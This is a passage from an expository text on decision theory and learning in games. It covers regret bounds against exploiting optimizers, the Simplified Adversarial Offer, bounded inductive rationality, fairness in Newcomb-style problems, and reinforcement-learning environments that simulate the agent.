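Low external regret protects the learner much better in zero-sum games, where the learner loses whatever the optimizer gains. Suppose a goalkeeper is learning which way to dive against a kicker who would score half the time if both played optimally. If the goalkeeper's regret over 10,000 kicks is at most 100 goals, even a kicker who knows the learning rule can expect at most 5,100 goals.

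In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study a learner that works from inaccurate records of past payoffs. They prove that, for a standard learning rate and under suitable conditions, an optimizer can still earn a surplus despite these errors. The surplus grows like $\sqrt T$, the same rate as the learner's usual regret bound.

Outside zero-sum games, finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan against a mean-based learner whose payoff per round is within a small fixed amount of the best plan's. But a plan that is far from optimal can still harm the learner, and a harmful plan can be as simple as switching actions halfway through, as in the previous game.

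### Choosing a learning algorithm as a commitment

A learner with a public algorithm can also influence how others treat it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, consider a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. One algorithm dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much in the long run against every optimizer, and more against some. They prove that in some games other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights and similar no-regret methods, but that no algorithm dominates one with sublinear swap regret.

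The proof uses an algorithm's "menu", the set of long-run distributions over joint actions that an optimizer can bring about against it. All algorithms with sublinear swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret algorithm contains it. A learner can add an outcome to its menu by following a schedule of moves for both players that produces the outcome, and returning to its original algorithm if the optimizer departs from the schedule.

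The learner can gain from this in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner with sublinear swap regret almost always defects, so an optimizer with the usual payoffs defects too, and each gets 1. If the learner adds mutual cooperation to its menu, the same optimizer chooses it and each gets 3, but the learner then has an external regret of 2 per round.

The offer can also lower the learner's payoff. An optimizer that maximizes the players' combined payoff would cooperate even with a learner that always defects, for a total of 5, but it prefers mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. Against this optimizer, the offer lowers the learner's payoff from 5 to 3. If the optimizer has the usual payoffs with probability $q$ and maximizes the combined payoff otherwise, the learner's expected payoff is $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$ from always defecting and 3 from offering cooperation, so the offer is better when $q$ is above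 one half.

This calculates policy-level expected utility with learning algorithms as the policies. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows how to find the best algorithm for a given prior over optimizers. The computation is efficient if the learner considers only no-regret algorithms. Without that restriction, the method efficiently approximates the optimum only when the game is small or there are few types of optimizer. But the restriction rules out the offer of cooperation, so it can greatly reduce the learner's expected utility.

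### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The optimizers discussed so far respond to a learner over many rounds, but a predictor that can run the agent's program can respond within a single round. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld and colleagues describe the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which the agent chooses between two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise.

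An agent that picks the safe option gets 1/2 when the risky one would have given 1, and an agent that picks the risky option gets 0 when the safe one would have given 1/2. Every deterministic agent therefore has a regret of 1/2 in every round, compared with the better option in that round. Switching between the options can reduce but not eliminate external regret, which uses the weaker benchmark of the best fixed option. If the agent picks the safe option in a share $x$ of rounds, it averages $x/2$, while always picking the safe option would have averaged 1/2 and always picking the risky one would have averaged $x$. External regret is therefore smallest at $x=1/2$, where it is 1/4 per round.

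The offer is also a problem for standard expected utility theory, which assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would know which option its own program picks, and therefore what each option pays. But the option it doesn't pick always pays more, so a deterministic agent can't have this knowledge and also maximize expected utility.

Randomizing changes the problem, provided that the predictor runs the program with fresh random numbers and so learns nothing about the agent's actual draw. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks the safe option. The risky option then pays $p$ on average, and the agent's expected reward is

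$$\frac p2+(1-p)\,p.$$

| Probability of the safe option | Average payoff of the risky option | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent has no regret only if it picks each option half the time. This earns 0.5, the same as always playing safe. The best policy picks the safe option three quarters of the time and earns 0.5625, but its regret is 0.1875. If the predictor can copy the agent's random numbers, the agent gets nothing whenever it takes the risky option, so the best policy is to play safe every time.

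### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality that can be applied without knowing the payoffs of untaken options. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then observes only the reward it receives. It also considers hypotheses, which are sufficiently simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward.

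The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds $M$. If the hypothesis promises $h_t$ and the agent receives $r_t$, then its record up to round $T$ is

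$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t).$$

If the hypothesis outbids the agent's estimate infinitely often, its record in those rounds must go to minus infinity.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis might recommend the safe option and promise 1/2. The safe option always yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds, so its long-run average reward must also be at least 1/2. Because the risky option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the safe option almost all the time. Another hypothesis might recommend the risky option and promise 1. Its record falls by 1 with every test, which justifies ignoring it. The theory doesn't count the rounds where the agent played safe, although this hypothesis would have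 been right about the risky option in all of them.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example $1/(ni^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so even one with a poor record eventually gets tested again. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance paid to all hypotheses, which grows slowly and is only about 24 after a million rounds.

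Suppose hypothesis 1 promises 1/2 for the safe option and hypothesis 2 promises 1 for the risky one. Hypothesis 2 must save slightly more than 1/2 to win an auction, and it loses that amount each time it wins. Over a million rounds, its allowance adds up to about 3.6, enough to win about seven times.

The agent needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis.

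These agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option yields at least some known reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. If the predictor is always right, one-boxing pays a million every time, so the agent must average at least a million, which it can't do if it regularly takes both boxes. A similar theorem covers options with random rewards of known average value. The minimum reward these theorems guarantee can be lower than what the best policy earns. In the adversarial offer with fresh random numbers, the guarantee is still only 1/2, although a randomizing agent can earn 0.5625.

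### Two inductive agents in a game

The same standard allows two agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. A player's pure maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single action. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can converge to a distribution of joint actions arbitrarily close to any distribution that gives both players more than this payoff. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma the pure maximin payoff is 1, so the agents can converge close to mutual cooperation, which pays 3, or close to mutual defection.

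For cooperation to last, each agent needs evidence against the hypothesis that it would receive 5 by defecting. In the proof, the two agents use shared randomness to decide when to run tests. Whenever one tests defection, the other defects in the same round, so the tester receives 1 and the hypothesis looks false. This proves that pairs of agents that keep cooperating exist, but two agents built separately would have no reason to time their tests this way. If one tested defection while the other cooperated, it would receive 5, as the hypothesis predicts.

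### For and against randomizing

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent can achieve sublinear external regret only if it can randomize independently of the environment. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents nearly always can, because a predictor would need to know the machine's exact state and all of its inputs as well as its source code. But they object to building this assumption into a standard of rationality. They argue that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and that it would be odd for a theory of learning to depend on the rarity of situations in which an agent can't randomize.

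They also object to how regret minimization uses the randomness. In their version of Newcomb's problem, regret minimization leads to the lowest possible reward. In the adversarial offer, it leads to even odds, although the agent could earn an eighth more by using its own randomness. Their theory, by contrast, permits randomizing but doesn't require it.

The case for regret bounds is strongest when the opponent is hostile. Suppose a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick gets 1 for diving the right way and 0 otherwise. The pure maximin payoff is 0, because a kicker who foresees the dive can always shoot the other way. The theory of bounded inductive rationality guarantees only this payoff. A goalkeeper who randomizes and has sublinear external regret averages at least 1/2 in the long run, even if the kicker knows the algorithm.

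Regret bounds also hold for finite numbers of rounds, while the theory of inductive agents describes only the limit. The goalkeeper needs no prior over kickers and no hypothesis about how they think. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues observe that this generality is also a weakness, because most opponents pursue their own interests rather than trying to harm the learner. A learner that ignores what it knows about those interests may miss gains from cooperation.

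### Penalties for the procedure itself

An environment might punish an agent for its decision procedure regardless of which action the agent chooses. Suppose someone fines every regret-minimizing agent 100, whatever it does. The fine lowers the utility of every option and the benchmark by 100. This changes neither regret nor the ranking of the options by expected utility, so the agent has no reason to act differently.

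The fine does matter to someone deciding what kind of agent to build, because they might avoid it by choosing another procedure. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues had already moved the problem of bounded rationality from the agent to its designer by asking which program performs best on a given machine. But an environment that can predict the designer can create the same paradoxes for the designer.

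Penalties of this kind also mean that no decision theory can do best in every environment. For any theory, an environment could give a prize to everyone except the agents who follow that theory. Defenders of functional decision theory therefore judge theories by their results in "fair" problems, where an agent's payoff depends on what it does or would do, and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair because the million depends only on the predicted choice. Greene similarly calls a problem "theory-extensional" if the conditions for reward make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and sets other problems aside as irrelevant to how effective a theory is.

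A two-boxer can object that this definition of fairness favors functional decision theory. The theory supposes that the output of the agent's algorithm changes, and the definition counts problems as fair when their payoffs depend on that output. A causal decision theorist could instead call a problem fair only if predictions of the agent don't affect the payoffs. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and two-boxers wouldn't have to explain why they earn less in it. Pseudocausality, the condition under which infra-Bayesian agents do well, similarly excludes the version with transparent boxes.

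The functional theorist's definition of fairness can be justified without assuming the theory. Any decision theory could recommend one-boxing, but if the environment fines agents for following a particular theory, no recommendation from that theory would help them. Problems that are fair in this sense therefore test a theory's advice. This is a good reason to ignore the fine when comparing theories, but it does not show that advice about policies matters more than advice about acts, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

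Greene's experiment, which varies the decision theory that people use, makes the exclusion harder to defend. In a world that fined causal decision theorists, it would show that following causal decision theory makes people poorer. Greene needs a separate reason to disregard that result, and a two-boxer can ask why the same reason doesn't apply to the million that the predictor gives one-boxers.

### Environments that simulate the agent

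What an agent would do is also hard to separate from how it decides. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that can run a copy of the agent on events that never happened and base rewards on what the copy does. They point out that one-boxing is optimal when Newcomb's problem takes this form.

In the Tempting Button environment, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives −1. In the other rounds, the environment checks whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one. If so, the reward is −1, and otherwise it is 1. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, and an agent that never pushes one averages 0.5.

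The agent with the lower reward has the lower external regret. When there is a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing, and in other rounds the agent's action makes no difference. Always pushing therefore has no external regret, while never pushing has an external regret of 0.5 per round. Policy regret is 1 per round for always pushing and zero for never pushing. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, and repeated the test five times.

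| Algorithm | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

An agent that pushes with probability $p$ averages $0.5-p$, so A2C did about as badly as an agent that pushes every button, and PPO did about as badly as one that pushes three in four buttons.

Another of their environments rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. In each round, it computes what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets 1 if its actual action matches and −1 otherwise. An agent that always takes the same action gets 1 every time, while one whose actions depend on its rewards may get −1 because it has learned. A third environment rewards the agent for behaving as if it had a particular learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly new experience changes its behavior.

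All three environments are fair if an agent's behavior includes what it would do in every imaginable history, since two programs that always act alike get the same rewards. Yet the last two reward or punish agents for how they learn. An environment could likewise penalize regret minimizers without inspecting their code, for example by reducing the reward of any agent that would end up always defecting against tit-for-tat. A definition of fairness could exclude such penalties by counting only what the agent would do in the problem at hand, but it would need a rule for where one problem ends and another begins.

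Alexander and colleagues propose to measure an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its average reward across 25 equally weighted environments, including these three. They do not try to exclude unfair environments, and they chose the 25 partly for their paradoxes and counterintuitive winning strategies. A different selection could rank the same agents differently.
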